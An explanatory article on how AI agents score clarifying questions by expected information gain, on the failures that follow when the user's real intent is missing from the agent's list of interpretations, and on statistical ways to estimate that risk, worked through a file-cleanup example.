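# When the user's real intent is not among the interpretations an AI agent has generated

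## How an agent scores its questions, and what the score takes for granted

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that can also use tools to open files, run commands or send messages on a person's behalf. People often give agents requests that could mean several things. The agent can settle on one reading and act, or ask a clarifying question to learn more about what the person meant. Acting on the wrong reading can do lasting damage. For example, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 news report of an agent from the coding platform Replit that wiped a company's code base.

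Answering questions takes the user time, so researchers have looked for ways to pick the question that helps most. In a common method, the agent lists several specific things the user may have meant, works out how far the answer to each possible question would narrow the list, and asks the question that should narrow it most. Each item on the list is an interpretation, or hypothesis, and the whole list is the hypothesis set. The method doesn't allow for a missing intent, which occurs when what the user really wants matches no item in the set.

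### The question loop

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, set the method out as a loop. The letters BED stand for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative experiment to run next. A question to the user takes the place of the experiment and the user's answer takes the place of the result. Suppose a user types "clean up the reports folder". One turn of the loop goes like this:

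1. The agent has its language model generate interpretations that fit the request and any answers so far. For the reports folder it produces four: delete duplicates, delete files over a year old, sort files into folders by year, and rename files to one scheme.
2. It gives each interpretation a weight, the probability that this is what the user meant. With nothing to favour any of the four, each gets 0.25.
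3. It generates candidate questions and predicts, for each interpretation, how a user with that intent would answer. These predicted probabilities are the user model, which statisticians call the likelihood.
4. It scores the candidates and asks the best one.
5. It updates the weights in the light of the answer and goes round again, until one interpretation is probable enough to act on or the agent has used up its questions.

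Step 5 uses Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the weight of each interpretation by the probability of the user's answer under that interpretation, then divides each result by their sum so that the weights again add up to one. Suppose the agent asks "Should any files be removed?" and the user says no. If the user model assumes users always answer as predicted, no one who wanted either kind of deletion could have said no, so both deletions drop to zero, and sorting and renaming rise to 0.5 each. A more cautious user model might allow a one-in-ten chance that the user gives the opposite answer, which would leave the two deletions at 0.05 each and sorting and renaming at 0.45 each.

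Published versions of the loop differ mainly in where the weights come from. Choudhury and colleagues found that a language model by default puts too much probability on a few hypotheses. They therefore ask it for varied batches of hypotheses, discard those that contradict earlier answers and weight the rest equally. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, also use equal weights, because the model's preferences may not match the user's. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead have a language model grade how well each interpretation fits the conversation, and turn the grades into weights.

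### How the score works

The score in step 4 is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p × log2(p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 2 bits, and an answer that narrows them to two equally likely ones leaves 1 bit.

Before asking, the agent does not know what answer it will get, so it calculates an average. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average drop in its uncertainty, in bits, that it predicts from asking a question. The most convenient way to compute it is:

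EIG = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer given each interpretation

The entropy of the predicted answer measures how unsure the agent is about what the user will say. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the user's intent, because people can be vague or changeable. Subtracting the average removes that part and leaves the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing the intent. Choudhury and colleagues note that this equals the expected fall in entropy over the interpretations. They prefer to work with answers because a multiple-choice question has only a few, while the probabilities a language model assigns to long descriptions of intent are a poor guide to its real uncertainty.

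For the reports folder, with answers that the agent treats as certain, the predictions and scores are:

| Interpretation | Weight | "Should any files be removed?" | "Should files be moved into new folders?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicates | 0.25 | yes | no |
| Delete files over a year old | 0.25 | yes | no |
| Sort files into folders by year | 0.25 | no | yes |
| Rename files to one scheme | 0.25 | no | no |
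| EIG | | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

Since each interpretation fixes the answer, the subtracted average is zero and the score is the entropy of the predicted answer. The agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for the removal question, which scores 1 bit, and 0.25 for the folder question, which scores 0.81. The folder score can also be calculated from the uncertainty left among the interpretations. A "yes" would leave none, and a "no" would leave three equally likely interpretations, or 1.58 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1.19 bits, which is 0.81 below the starting 2. The removal question scores higher, so the agent asks it. Kobalczyk and colleagues prove that when the interpretations are equally likely and each fixes the answer, the best yes/no question splits the set in half.

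The subtracted average matters once answers are uncertain. If "Do you open this folder often?" is equally likely to get a yes or a no under each of the four interpretations, its answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but the subtracted average is also 1 bit, so the score is zero. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent must guess a celebrity. In their illustrative figures, asking whether the person is European scores 0.80 bits, while asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01, although the two answers are almost equally hard to predict. The researchers criticise several earlier methods for treating all answers as certain and so losing this distinction.

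### Where the closed-world assumption enters

The agent correctly calculates from its list of interpretations that the removal question is worth 1 bit. That value applies to the actual conversation only if the list includes the user's real intent. This condition, called the closed-world assumption, enters the calculation through both the weights and the predicted answers.

The four weights of 0.25 add up to one, which leaves no probability for any intent outside the list. Updating with Bayes' rule doesn't change this, because dividing by the sum redistributes all the probability among the remaining interpretations. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When an answer rules out the third, the first rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The agent has just learned that an option it gave a 50% probability is false, yet it can only become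 more confident in the other two.

The predicted answers are restricted in the same way. To find the probability of a "yes", the agent averages over the interpretations it has listed, as though every possible user held one of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by simulation. Their agent repeatedly draws an intent at random from its weighted list and has a language model reply as a user with that intent would, so it never simulates a user with an unlisted intent. Instead of maximising EIG, their main method scores a question by its value of information, which is how much asking it should improve the agent's eventual action. But it estimates that value from the same simulated users, so it still assumes that the user's intent is on the list.

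Some authors write the assumption into their definitions. Hu and colleagues begin with a "possibility space" that contains every option, exactly one of which is true. In medical diagnosis, this is the set of all diseases relevant to the case, and one of their test sets has only five. They call this the closed-set setting, and it is reasonable for a short list that somebody has checked. In their open-set setting, the language model writes its own list and revises it as the conversation goes on. The rest of the method is the same in both settings, so at each turn the weights still add up to one over the options the model has written.

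*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. In its set-up, an ambiguous request has a fixed number of acceptable responses, the user intends one of them, and each response corresponds to exactly one clarifying answer. Zhang and Choi say they assume this correspondence for simplicity. It holds by design in their experiments, because the datasets label the interpretations of each request and a language model wrote one clarifying answer for each label, so a simulated user could not give a reply that fell outside the labelled interpretations.

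*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) also assumes that the user's real intent is among the candidates, but this is harder to spot because the method never lists intents. Several language models answer the same request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and each group's share of the answers becomes its probability. The method scores a clarifying question by how much one simulated user reply reduces the entropy of the groups. The shares add up to one, so a meaning that none of the models thought of has a probability of zero. If every model misreads the request in the same way, the entropy is zero, and by that measure the request looks perfectly clear. *CLAIM* partly guards against this with a separate model that judges whether the request lacks essential information, because matching answers can come from an incomplete request.

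*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) considers a database assistant that may be unsure both what a query means and whether the stored data are right. It guarantees a correct answer if the true combination of meaning and data is in the set the assistant started with and the user answers truthfully, because truthful replies never rule out the true combination. If that combination was never in the set, truthful replies cannot ensure a correct answer.

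Short lists of interpretations are popular largely because they reduce computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating expected information gain (EIG) exactly would require too much computation, because it would have to cover an open-ended space of goals and replies for every candidate question. The paper avoids a list by training a model to ask questions on tasks whose true goal is on record. The model is rewarded according to how much each exchange raises the probability it gives to that goal. A deployed agent has no such record to check its questions against.

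### Three faults that can look like a missing intent

An agent may misunderstand its user even though the list is complete, and it needs a different remedy when that happens.

The agent may have listed the right interpretation but given it too little weight. Suppose the user wants the files renamed, and the agent starts with renaming at 0.01 and the other three interpretations at 0.33 each. If answers are certain, "no" to removing files and "no" to new folders raise renaming from 0.01 to 1. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being the opposite of the true one, the same two replies raise it only to about 0.08, but further answers will keep raising it. Ordinary questioning can therefore correct a weight that is too low, but not a weight of zero. Unequal weights are not a mistake in themselves. Zhang and Choi note that "She's from Boston" rarely means the Boston in Georgia, and an assistant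 that treated both cities as equally likely would ask many pointless questions.

Even when the right interpretation is on the list with a fair weight, the agent's user model can be wrong, so that the user does not answer as the agent predicts. Someone who wants duplicates deleted might say "no" to "Should any files be removed?" because they think of deleting spare copies as keeping every report. An agent that treats answers as certain then permanently eliminates the correct interpretation. An agent that allows a one-in-ten chance that the user answers unexpectedly lowers its weight from 0.25 to 0.05, and later answers can restore it. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but leave such replies out of their model for simplicity.

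Statisticians use the word misspecification when no hypothesis in a model describes the real source of the data. The term covers both a wrong user model and a missing intent, so a reassuring result about one can be mistaken for a result about both. Choudhury and colleagues report that their method holds up under misspecification, based on a test in which one language model asked the questions and a different one answered them. That test gives evidence about a wrong user model, but little about a user whose intent the agent has failed to list.

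The user may also not have decided what they want. Someone can ask for a tidier folder without having thought about whether last year's reports should stay. The weights on the list represent doubt about an intent that already exists, but in this case a question may prompt the user to decide, and the answer may change if the agent asks again after showing an example.

The user who typed "clean up the reports folder" knows what they want and will answer every question truthfully. They want the agent to correct the formatting inside the reports, and none of its four interpretations involves changing the contents of a file. Asking "Should anything inside the files change?" would reveal this, but the answer is "no" under all four interpretations, so the agent scores the question at zero bits and instead asks whether to remove files.

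## What happens when the real intent is missing

The agent first asks this user "Should any files be removed?" The user wants the formatting inside the reports corrected, so the truthful answer is "no". As before, an agent that treats answers as certain then assigns a probability of 0.5 each to sorting and renaming. "Should files be moved into new folders?" separates those two and scores 1 bit, so the agent asks it next. The user truthfully says "no" again, and the probability of renaming rises to 1.

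The agent began with 2 bits of uncertainty, predicted that each question would remove 1 bit, and now calculates that none is left. A user who did want the files renamed would have given the same two answers, so the agent could not have detected its mistake from the replies. It renames every report in the folder, which the user never asked for and which may break links to the old names.

### The same conversation with a more forgiving user model

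An agent can allow for people sometimes answering wrongly. Suppose its user model gives every answer a 5% chance of being a slip, meaning the opposite of what the interpretation predicts. A "no" to removing files then multiplies the weight of each deletion by 0.05 and the weights of sorting and renaming by 0.95, before the usual rescaling. The user's truthful answers change the weights as follows:

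| Answers so far | Each of the two deletions | Sort | Rename | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| "No" to removing files | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 1.29 bits |
| Also "no" to moving files | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.79 bits |
| Also "no" to renaming files | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |

After two answers, the renaming interpretation has a probability of 0.86. An agent that acts once an interpretation reaches 0.8 will rename the files. An agent that waits for 0.95 will ask "Should files be renamed?" and expect a "yes" with probability 0.83. When the user says "no", all four interpretations return to exactly 0.25.

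The result is exact because each interpretation predicted two of the three answers correctly. The deletion interpretations were wrong about removing files, sorting was wrong about moving them, and renaming was wrong about renaming them. So each interpretation gives the three answers the same probability, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%, and the interpretations would tie at any other slip rate too. In effect, the agent has concluded that one of the user's three truthful answers was a slip, but it can't tell which.

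The agent now has the same weights it started with, so it calculates the same scores. "Should any files be removed?" again scores highest, at 0.71 bits (below the earlier 1 bit because of possible slips). The agent's model gave three "no" answers in a row only a 4.5% chance, which might have been a warning. But Bayes' rule divides by that probability to make the weights add up to one, so the weights don't show how unlikely the answers were. An agent has to record that probability separately, as a measure of surprise.

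If the agent instead treats answers as certain, then once renaming has a probability of 1, every further question scores zero and the agent has no reason to ask another. It may still check before acting, by asking something like "Shall I rename the files?" If the user says no, that answer has a probability of zero under renaming, and the other three interpretations are already at zero. The weights then sum to zero, and Bayes' rule divides by that sum, so the agent can't compute valid new weights.

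### False convergence, an emptied set and a loop

The example can end in three ways, depending on the agent's settings.

**False convergence** happens when the real intent is missing and the agent becomes confident in a listed interpretation. It happens to the agent that treats answers as certain, and to the forgiving agent if its threshold for acting is 0.86 or lower. It's usually the most harmful of the three outcomes because the agent acts on the wrong interpretation. It's less likely if the agent assumes a higher slip rate. After the same two answers, the probability of renaming is 0.75 with 10% slips and 0.97 with 1% slips. But a higher rate also means more questions for users whose intent is on the list.

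When the user's answers rule out every interpretation, the agent is left with an **empty set**. Software can at least detect this error, and what happens next depends on how the programmer handles it. The agent might generate new interpretations, or it might start again from the old list and ask the user the same questions again.

If the forgiving agent waits for a probability of 0.95, it never gets there and keeps asking confident but irrelevant questions in a loop. If it always breaks ties between questions in the same way, renaming has a probability of 0.86 after the fifth, eighth and eleventh answers, and all four interpretations are equally likely after the sixth, ninth and twelfth. What happens to the folder then depends on the limit on the number of questions. If the limit is 20 and the agent acts on its best guess when it runs out, it renames the files. If the limit is 21, it ends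 with a four-way tie.

A real language model would probably reword its questions when it repeated them. The second time, it might ask "Are there any reports you no longer need?" Every question would sound sensible, and the user could answer them all truthfully without the contents of the files ever coming up.

### Why a high score is no protection

A question's score doesn't depend on what the user actually wants. Its formula contains only the weights of the listed interpretations and the answers the agent predicts under each. At the start of the conversation, each question would have the same score even if the user had a different intent.

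EIG measures how much the listed interpretations disagree. It is high when each interpretation makes a confident prediction and the predictions differ. Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program picks its own training examples, use the same quantity to choose examples. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) notes that they usually call it the score for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". The four interpretations of the reports request disagree about removing files, so the question about removal scored well. They agree about the contents of the files, so the question about contents scored zero, even though it was the only one that would have exposed the mistake.

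A developer can't catch the problem by comparing predicted gains with achieved ones, because the two matched exactly in the first version of the conversation. The gain measures only how much more concentrated the agent's beliefs became, not whether they became more accurate.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, use a measure that separates the two. They judge a change in belief from the viewpoint of the correct model. The experimenter gains information if the new belief gives the truth more probability than the old one did, and loses information if it gives the truth less. The measure can therefore be negative, unlike the usual expected gain.

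This is easy to calculate when the right interpretation is on the list but the user model is wrong, as with the user who wants duplicates deleted but says "no" to removing files. With a 5% slip rate, the agent's uncertainty falls by 0.71 bits, which it counts as a gain. But the probability it gives the true interpretation falls from 0.25 to 0.025, a loss of log2(0.25 ÷ 0.025), or 3.3 bits.

The same calculation fails for the user who wants the formatting corrected. The true intent has zero probability both before and after the question, so the ratio of the two is undefined. Catanach and Das assume that the correct model and the wrong one describe the same unknown quantities, so both can assign a probability to the true value. An agent whose interpretations leave out the real intent doesn't meet that condition.

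### Which wrong interpretation wins

Research on how Bayesian beliefs behave when every hypothesis is wrong may help explain why the agent settled on renaming rather than sorting or deleting. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. When the model is right, belief normally concentrates on the true value as data accumulate. Berk showed that when the model is wrong, belief ends up confined to a set of one or more hypotheses. The set depends on the model, on which hypotheses had any probability to begin with, and on the real source of the data.

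The members of this set are the hypotheses closest to the real source in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the source's data. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's real probability and the probability the hypothesis gives it, with each observation weighted by its real probability. The divergence is zero when a hypothesis matches the source exactly, and it grows as the hypothesis gives lower probabilities to things that happen. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence in a much broader class of models, including those with infinitely many parameters.

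The divergence is simple to work out for the reports folder, because this user always says "no" to the agent's three questions. With 5% slips, an interpretation that predicts "no" has a divergence of −log2(0.95), or 0.07 bits, on that question. An interpretation that predicts "yes" has −log2(0.05), or 4.32 bits. How close each interpretation is to the user overall depends on which questions the agent has asked. Here is what the same truthful user leads the agent to believe after each possible pair of questions:

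| Two questions asked | Leading interpretation | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Removing files, moving files | Rename | 0.86 |
| Removing files, renaming files | Sort into folders | 0.86 |
| Moving files, renaming files | Delete (both kinds together) | 0.95 |

In each row, the leading interpretation has an average divergence of 0.07 bits per answer, while its rivals have 2.2. The agent favours whichever interpretation it has not yet asked about. The last row is the most worrying, because the user only wants tidier formatting but the agent is 95% sure that files should be deleted. An agent that follows EIG wouldn't start with that pair, but one that works through a fixed list of questions could.

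The closest interpretation may still be far from right. Divergence measures how well an interpretation predicts the user's answers, not how satisfied the user would be if the agent acted on it. Renaming the files is the closest interpretation after the first two questions, but it would leave the formatting unchanged.

When all three questions are asked equally often, the four interpretations tie at 1.49 bits per answer. Such a tie does not generally lead an agent to spread its belief evenly, although the belief is even after the third answer in the example. Berk gives a case in which belief over the tied hypotheses never settles down. When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a large sample can also leave nearly all the belief on one of them, and which one depends on chance.

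The reports folder example can also illustrate this. Suppose the agent picks one of the three questions at random, thirty times. Whenever an interpretation fails to predict an answer that a rival predicted, the odds between them shift by a factor of 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Thirty random picks rarely split evenly, and if one topic gets just one more question than another, its matching interpretation falls behind the other's by 19 to 1. So the agent will usually be confident in one interpretation, and if it keeps asking, it will later be confident in a different one.

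### When the agent chooses its own evidence

Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem applies to a random sample from a fixed source. But when an agent asks questions, its current beliefs determine its next question and therefore which evidence it will see. Economists have studied this situation in people and firms that act on a wrong model and learn from the results. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) survey the field using a framework in which an agent chooses the best action within a limited class of models and forms its beliefs from the data its own actions generate.

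A central idea in research on misspecified learning is the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which an agent's action is the best one according to the hypotheses that are least wrong about the data that action produces. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) showed that the only possible long-run outcomes are uniform Berk-Nash equilibria, in which the action stays best however the agent divides its belief among those hypotheses. They also showed that for the strict version of these equilibria, some starting beliefs make the outcome as likely as one wishes. The agent's long-run action can therefore depend on its starting beliefs.

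These models reward agents for the results of their actions, while the clarifying agent chooses questions for the information they provide, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Their reasoning still helps explain the loop. Suppose the agent kept asking about removing files. The least wrong interpretations on that evidence are sorting and renaming, which agree about removing files, so the question would soon provide almost no information and the agent would move on. The same happens if it keeps asking about moving or renaming files, so it cycles through the three questions without settling on one. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already pointed out that a wrong model combined with self-generated evidence can produce this behaviour.

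Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions settle down in one family of such models. Their proof requires states and actions that vary continuously and beliefs that a single number can summarise. A short list of separate interpretations has neither property, so the result doesn't apply to the clarifying agent.

### What research on experimental design has found

Researchers in Bayesian experimental design have known for some time that a wrong model causes problems. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the experimenter relies on the model both to decide which data to collect and to interpret them. The method accounts for uncertainty about which hypothesis inside the model is true, but not about whether the model itself is right. They report that the procedure can occasionally fail catastrophically by repeatedly making similar queries, which produces a poor dataset.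 Catanach and Das give the same warning.

Rainforth and colleagues' clearest example is fitting a straight line. Suppose a scientist assumes that a plant's growth follows a straight line as the amount of fertiliser increases. Measurements at the lowest and highest amounts fix the slope best, so EIG always selects those two extremes, whatever the scientist believed beforehand. If growth really rises and then falls, the line may fit all the collected data well and still be badly wrong in the middle, where the scientist has taken no measurements.

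This finding also applies to clarifying questions, because it follows from the EIG score and not from anything special about lines. EIG is highest where the hypotheses disagree most. Straight lines disagree most at the ends of the range, so the experimenter never measures the middle. The four interpretations of "clean up the reports folder" disagree about moving, removing and renaming, so the agent never asks about the contents of the files. Both the experimenter and the agent therefore collect evidence that the model can explain.

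The agent can get stuck in a loop of repeated questions only if it believes that an earlier answer may have been a slip. If it treats answers as certain, a question that the user has already answered scores zero, so the agent has no reason to repeat it.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, show a different kind of failure. Their program tries to locate two objects on a flat surface by choosing where to measure the signal's strength. When the model is right, the standard method soon concentrates its measurements around both objects. When some measurements are corrupted and the model doesn't allow for it, the method explores badly and finds neither object. The researchers do better when they replace the likelihood with something that gives suspicious measurements less influence.

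A corrupted measurement is like a user misreading an agent's question. Barlas and colleagues cover outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but the true locations were always among the possibilities the program considered. Their experiment therefore bears on a wrong user model rather than a missing intent. Giving less influence to odd answers could even make a missing intent harder to find, because the method might discount a truthful answer that fits none of the listed interpretations.

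The most detailed account of how choosing data can make a wrong model's errors worse comes from Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, which they first released in 2025. They consider a researcher who wants to predict a number from an input, using a family of models that doesn't contain the true relationship. The "best" model is the member of the family that predicts most accurately over the inputs that matter in use. The "fitted" model is the one that the researcher gets from a limited set of chosen measurements. Tang and colleagues split the average squared error of the fitted model into three terms:

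error = (best − truth)² + (fitted − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (fitted − best)

Each term is an average over the inputs. The first comes from having the wrong family, and more data will not change it. The second comes from having limited data. The third, which is new, is called error amplification or de-amplification and depends on whether the other two errors point in the same direction.

Suppose the true value for one input is 10 and the best model predicts 12. If the fitted model predicts 13, the terms are 4, 1 and 4, for a squared error of 9. If the fitted model predicts 11, they are 4, 1 and −4, for a squared error of 1. In both cases the fitted model is one unit from the best model, but in the second the two mistakes partly cancel.

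Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. A factor for unrepresentative data multiplies everything else in the limit, including the error from having the wrong family. So a wrong model can do more damage if the researcher collects data mostly from unusual inputs. Tang and colleagues leave open how close the real error comes to this limit.

They then compared four ways of choosing data in simulations. The first picked inputs at random, the second used EIG alone, the third combined EIG with a preference for representative inputs, and the fourth also favoured inputs where the errors were likely to cancel. In the simplest test, the true relationship was a gentle curve and the model was a straight line. Each method chose ten inputs in each of 20 runs. The fourth method did best, followed by EIG plus representativeness, which beat both EIG alone and random choice. When the model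 could also be a curve, all four methods had similar errors, regardless of how representative the data were.

The fourth method also did best in two further tests. One was locating two sound sources with a model that was wrong about the signal's strength, and the other was choosing when to take blood samples with a model that was wrong about how the body absorbs a drug. In the sound test, the error from EIG alone rose slightly even as its data became more representative. Tang and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that EIG alone was choosing inputs that amplified the error. When they made the curve in the first test more extreme, versions of their own methods that gave little weight to representativeness did worse than random choice.

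These are small simulated problems, and much of the analysis applies only to predicting numbers. Errors can cancel when one prediction is too high and another too low, but interpretations such as "rename the files" and "correct the formatting" are not higher or lower than each other. The best straight line is often a usable approximation to a curve, whereas an agent that acts on the nearest wrong interpretation may do nothing the user wanted. So the third term and the fourth method have no clear equivalent for clarifying questions.

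The advice to collect representative data is also hard to apply to an agent's questions. Random sampling can help when fitting a curve because the researcher knows the full range of inputs, and random points will fall in the middle as well as at the ends. An agent has no such range of questions to sample from. It picks from candidates that a language model wrote, often based on the same four interpretations. If none of the candidates mentions formatting, choosing among them at random won't produce a question about it.

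The pattern of when selection does harm does carry over from these simulations. Choosing data by EIG reduced accuracy only when the model was also wrong. Tests of a clarifying agent in which every simulated user has an intent on the agent's list would therefore show the scoring method working well, but would not show how it behaves with the user who wants the formatting corrected.

Many methods that aim for robustness share this limit. Barlas and colleagues note that a common approach assumes the true model belongs to a known set of candidates and then chooses experiments that work across the set. Catanach and Das propose also measuring how well an experiment would distinguish the current model from an alternative, which is closer to what the agent needs. This measure would give a high score to the question "Should anything inside the files change?", provided someone had already supplied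 an alternative in which the answer is "yes".

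## Estimating how likely it is that the real intent is missing

An agent can estimate the chance that it has missed an interpretation, even though it cannot name the one it missed. Statisticians face the same problem when they sample from a collection whose full contents are unknown. For example, an ecologist who has trapped 20 moths of six species may want to know the chance that the next moth belongs to a seventh. This chance is called the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen in the sample.

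### Counting the meanings that occurred once

The standard estimate of the missing mass carries the names of the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of samples. Suppose the agent runs the same prompt 20 separate times, asking each time for one thing the user may have meant by "clean up the reports folder", and groups the replies by meaning:

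| Sampled meaning | Times it occurred |
|---|---|
| Delete duplicates | 9 |
| Delete files over a year old | 5 |
| Sort files into folders by year | 3 |
| Rename files to one scheme | 1 |
| Delete files over two years old | 1 |
| Sort files into folders by month | 1 |

Three meanings occurred once, so the estimated chance that another sample would give a meaning not in the table is 3/20, or 15%.

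This works because each of the 20 samples was equally likely to come last, if the samples are independent. All but three of them, the 17 in the three largest groups, share their meaning with at least one other sample. The chance that the last sample brought a new meaning was therefore 3 in 20, and the chance that the next one will is about the same or slightly lower.

An estimate from 20 samples is rough. One more meaning that occurred only once would raise it by 0.05, and a meaning that the model produces 5% of the time will be absent from 20 samples 36% of the time. The agent can still treat the listed interpretations as equally likely, as in the earlier sections, and use the counts only to estimate how likely it is that the real intent is missing.

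### Independent samples and reliable groups

Developers often ask a model for "five different interpretations" in a single prompt, which makes the Good-Turing estimate meaningless. Each of the five meanings occurs once, so the estimate is 5/5, or 100%, whatever the request. Running the prompt four times gives 20 interpretations, but each meaning can still occur only once per batch. Common meanings are undercounted and rare ones fill the remaining places, which usually makes the estimate too high.

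Prompts that ask for a varied batch of interpretations are still useful, because independent samples can cluster on a few answers. To illustrate the overconfidence of language models, Choudhury and colleagues show 200 independent samples drawn after two questions in their celebrity game. The samples were concentrated on a handful of very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, although the prompt had asked for a random choice and warned against the most obvious names. Varied batches give a wider list, but their counts can't be used to estimate probabilities. An agent can therefore use independent samples for the estimate and varied batches for the list.

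If the agent repeats the estimate later in the conversation, it should first discard samples that contradict the user's answers. In another of Choudhury and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among 15 suggestions after learning that the person was male.

The estimate also depends on how the agent groups the samples. Suppose it treats "over two years old" as a detail of deleting old files, and "by month" as a detail of sorting. The groups then match the agent's original four interpretations, with 9, 6, 4 and 1 samples, and the estimate falls to 1/20, or 0.05. Splitting one meaning into two because of its wording raises the estimate. A sensible rule is to group two samples together only if the agent would do the same thing to the folder for both. Deleting files after one year and after two leaves different files behind, so 0.15 is the better estimate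 here.

### An estimate about the model and not the user

A more serious limit is that, even with a perfect count, the Good-Turing estimate describes only what the model would produce if the agent kept sampling it, not what this user means.

The user in the running example wants the formatting inside the reports corrected. Suppose the model never suggests that, however often the agent samples it. After 200 samples, each of the six meanings in the table would probably have occurred several times, so none would have occurred just once and the estimate would be zero. But if one in five people who type this request want the formatting corrected, the real chance of a missing intent is at least 0.2. More sampling would not correct this error, because it only improves the estimate of what the model would suggest, not of what people want.

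*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this could happen. The researchers drew ten answers from each of six language models to each of 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions people had typed into Google, for which annotators listed the different things a question could mean. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, about half the sets of ten contained only one distinct answer, so the Good-Turing estimate for each of those sets is zero.

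The researchers then showed the model its own ten answers and let it choose whether to reply directly, ask a clarifying question or decline to answer. It mostly replied directly when the ten agreed. But annotators had marked about 54% of the questions it answered directly as ambiguous, compared with 58.5% of all the questions, so agreement among the samples was only weak evidence that a question had one meaning. For each question, the researchers had picked the intended meaning at random from the annotated ones. On the questions the model chose to answer directly, its ordinary answer matched the intended one 67% of the time. Some of the errors came from not knowing the facts, so the remaining 33% doesn't measure how often the intent was missing. Baan and colleagues stress that samples reflect what is probable under the model, and that ten identical answers can all be wrong.

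The estimate can also be too high. When a model's samples disagreed because it lacked a fact, it sometimes explained the disagreement by inventing an ambiguity. For example, it made up extra adaptations of a film to account for the different actors it had named. An agent that counted such inventions as rare interpretations would overestimate how many real ones it had yet to find.

### Calibrating on cases with a known answer

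Comparing the samples with what people turned out to want gets around this limit. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions with known answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single guess. A researcher adjusts the method on past cases so that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This is difficult with a language model because the right answer may not be among the samples. The paper therefore allows the set to include an extra element, "everything else", which stands for every answer the model has not yet produced.

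**When to stop sampling.** Each new sample reduces the missing mass, but on average by less than the one before. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction from another sample falls below a threshold. The researchers use past cases to set the threshold so that the average number of samples stays within a budget. They estimate the reduction as twice the number of meanings that occurred exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. With 20 samples and two such meanings, the estimate is 4/400, or 0.01.

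No meaning in the reports folder table occurred exactly twice, so the estimated reduction is zero and the method would stop, even though the estimated missing mass is still 0.15. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are hard to estimate from very few samples.

**When to add "everything else".** The method estimates each sampled answer's probability by scaling down its share of the samples to leave room for the missing mass. Each answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, and the score for "everything else" is 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The set contains everything that scores at or below a cut-off. For the reports folder, the estimated missing mass is 0.15, so deleting duplicates has a probability of 0.45 × 0.85, or 0.38, and a score of 0.62. "Everything else" scores 1.85. A cut-off of 0.9 would include only the three most common meanings, 1.5 would include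 all six, and 1.9 would also include "everything else".

The method sets the cut-off from past cases. Each case gets the score of its correct answer, or the score of "everything else" if the samples missed the correct answer. Suppose a developer has 40 past requests whose real intent later became clear, and the samples missed it in 8 of them. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 37th lowest of the 40 scores. The 32 requests whose intent was sampled all score 1 or less, so the 37th score belongs to a request whose intent was missing, and the cut-off is above 1. "Everything else" then appears in the sets for some new requests, starting with those that have the highest estimated missing mass. For 75% coverage, the cut-off would be the 31st lowest score, and the sets would not need "everything else".

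The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer, either by name or as part of "everything else", with at least the probability the researcher chose. This requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mixture of cases and that their order carries no information. Records of programmers' requests would therefore not support a guarantee for an accountant's requests. The guarantee also holds only on average across requests, so an agent could meet a 90% target overall and still miss the right answer on nearly every request about formatting.

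The guarantee holds even if the model's samples don't predict the right answers well, but then the sets become less useful. If the model keeps producing the same few wrong answers, its estimated missing mass is zero, so the case gets a score of 2, the highest possible. If well over 10% of past cases are like this, the cut-off for 90% coverage is 2 and every set includes "everything else".

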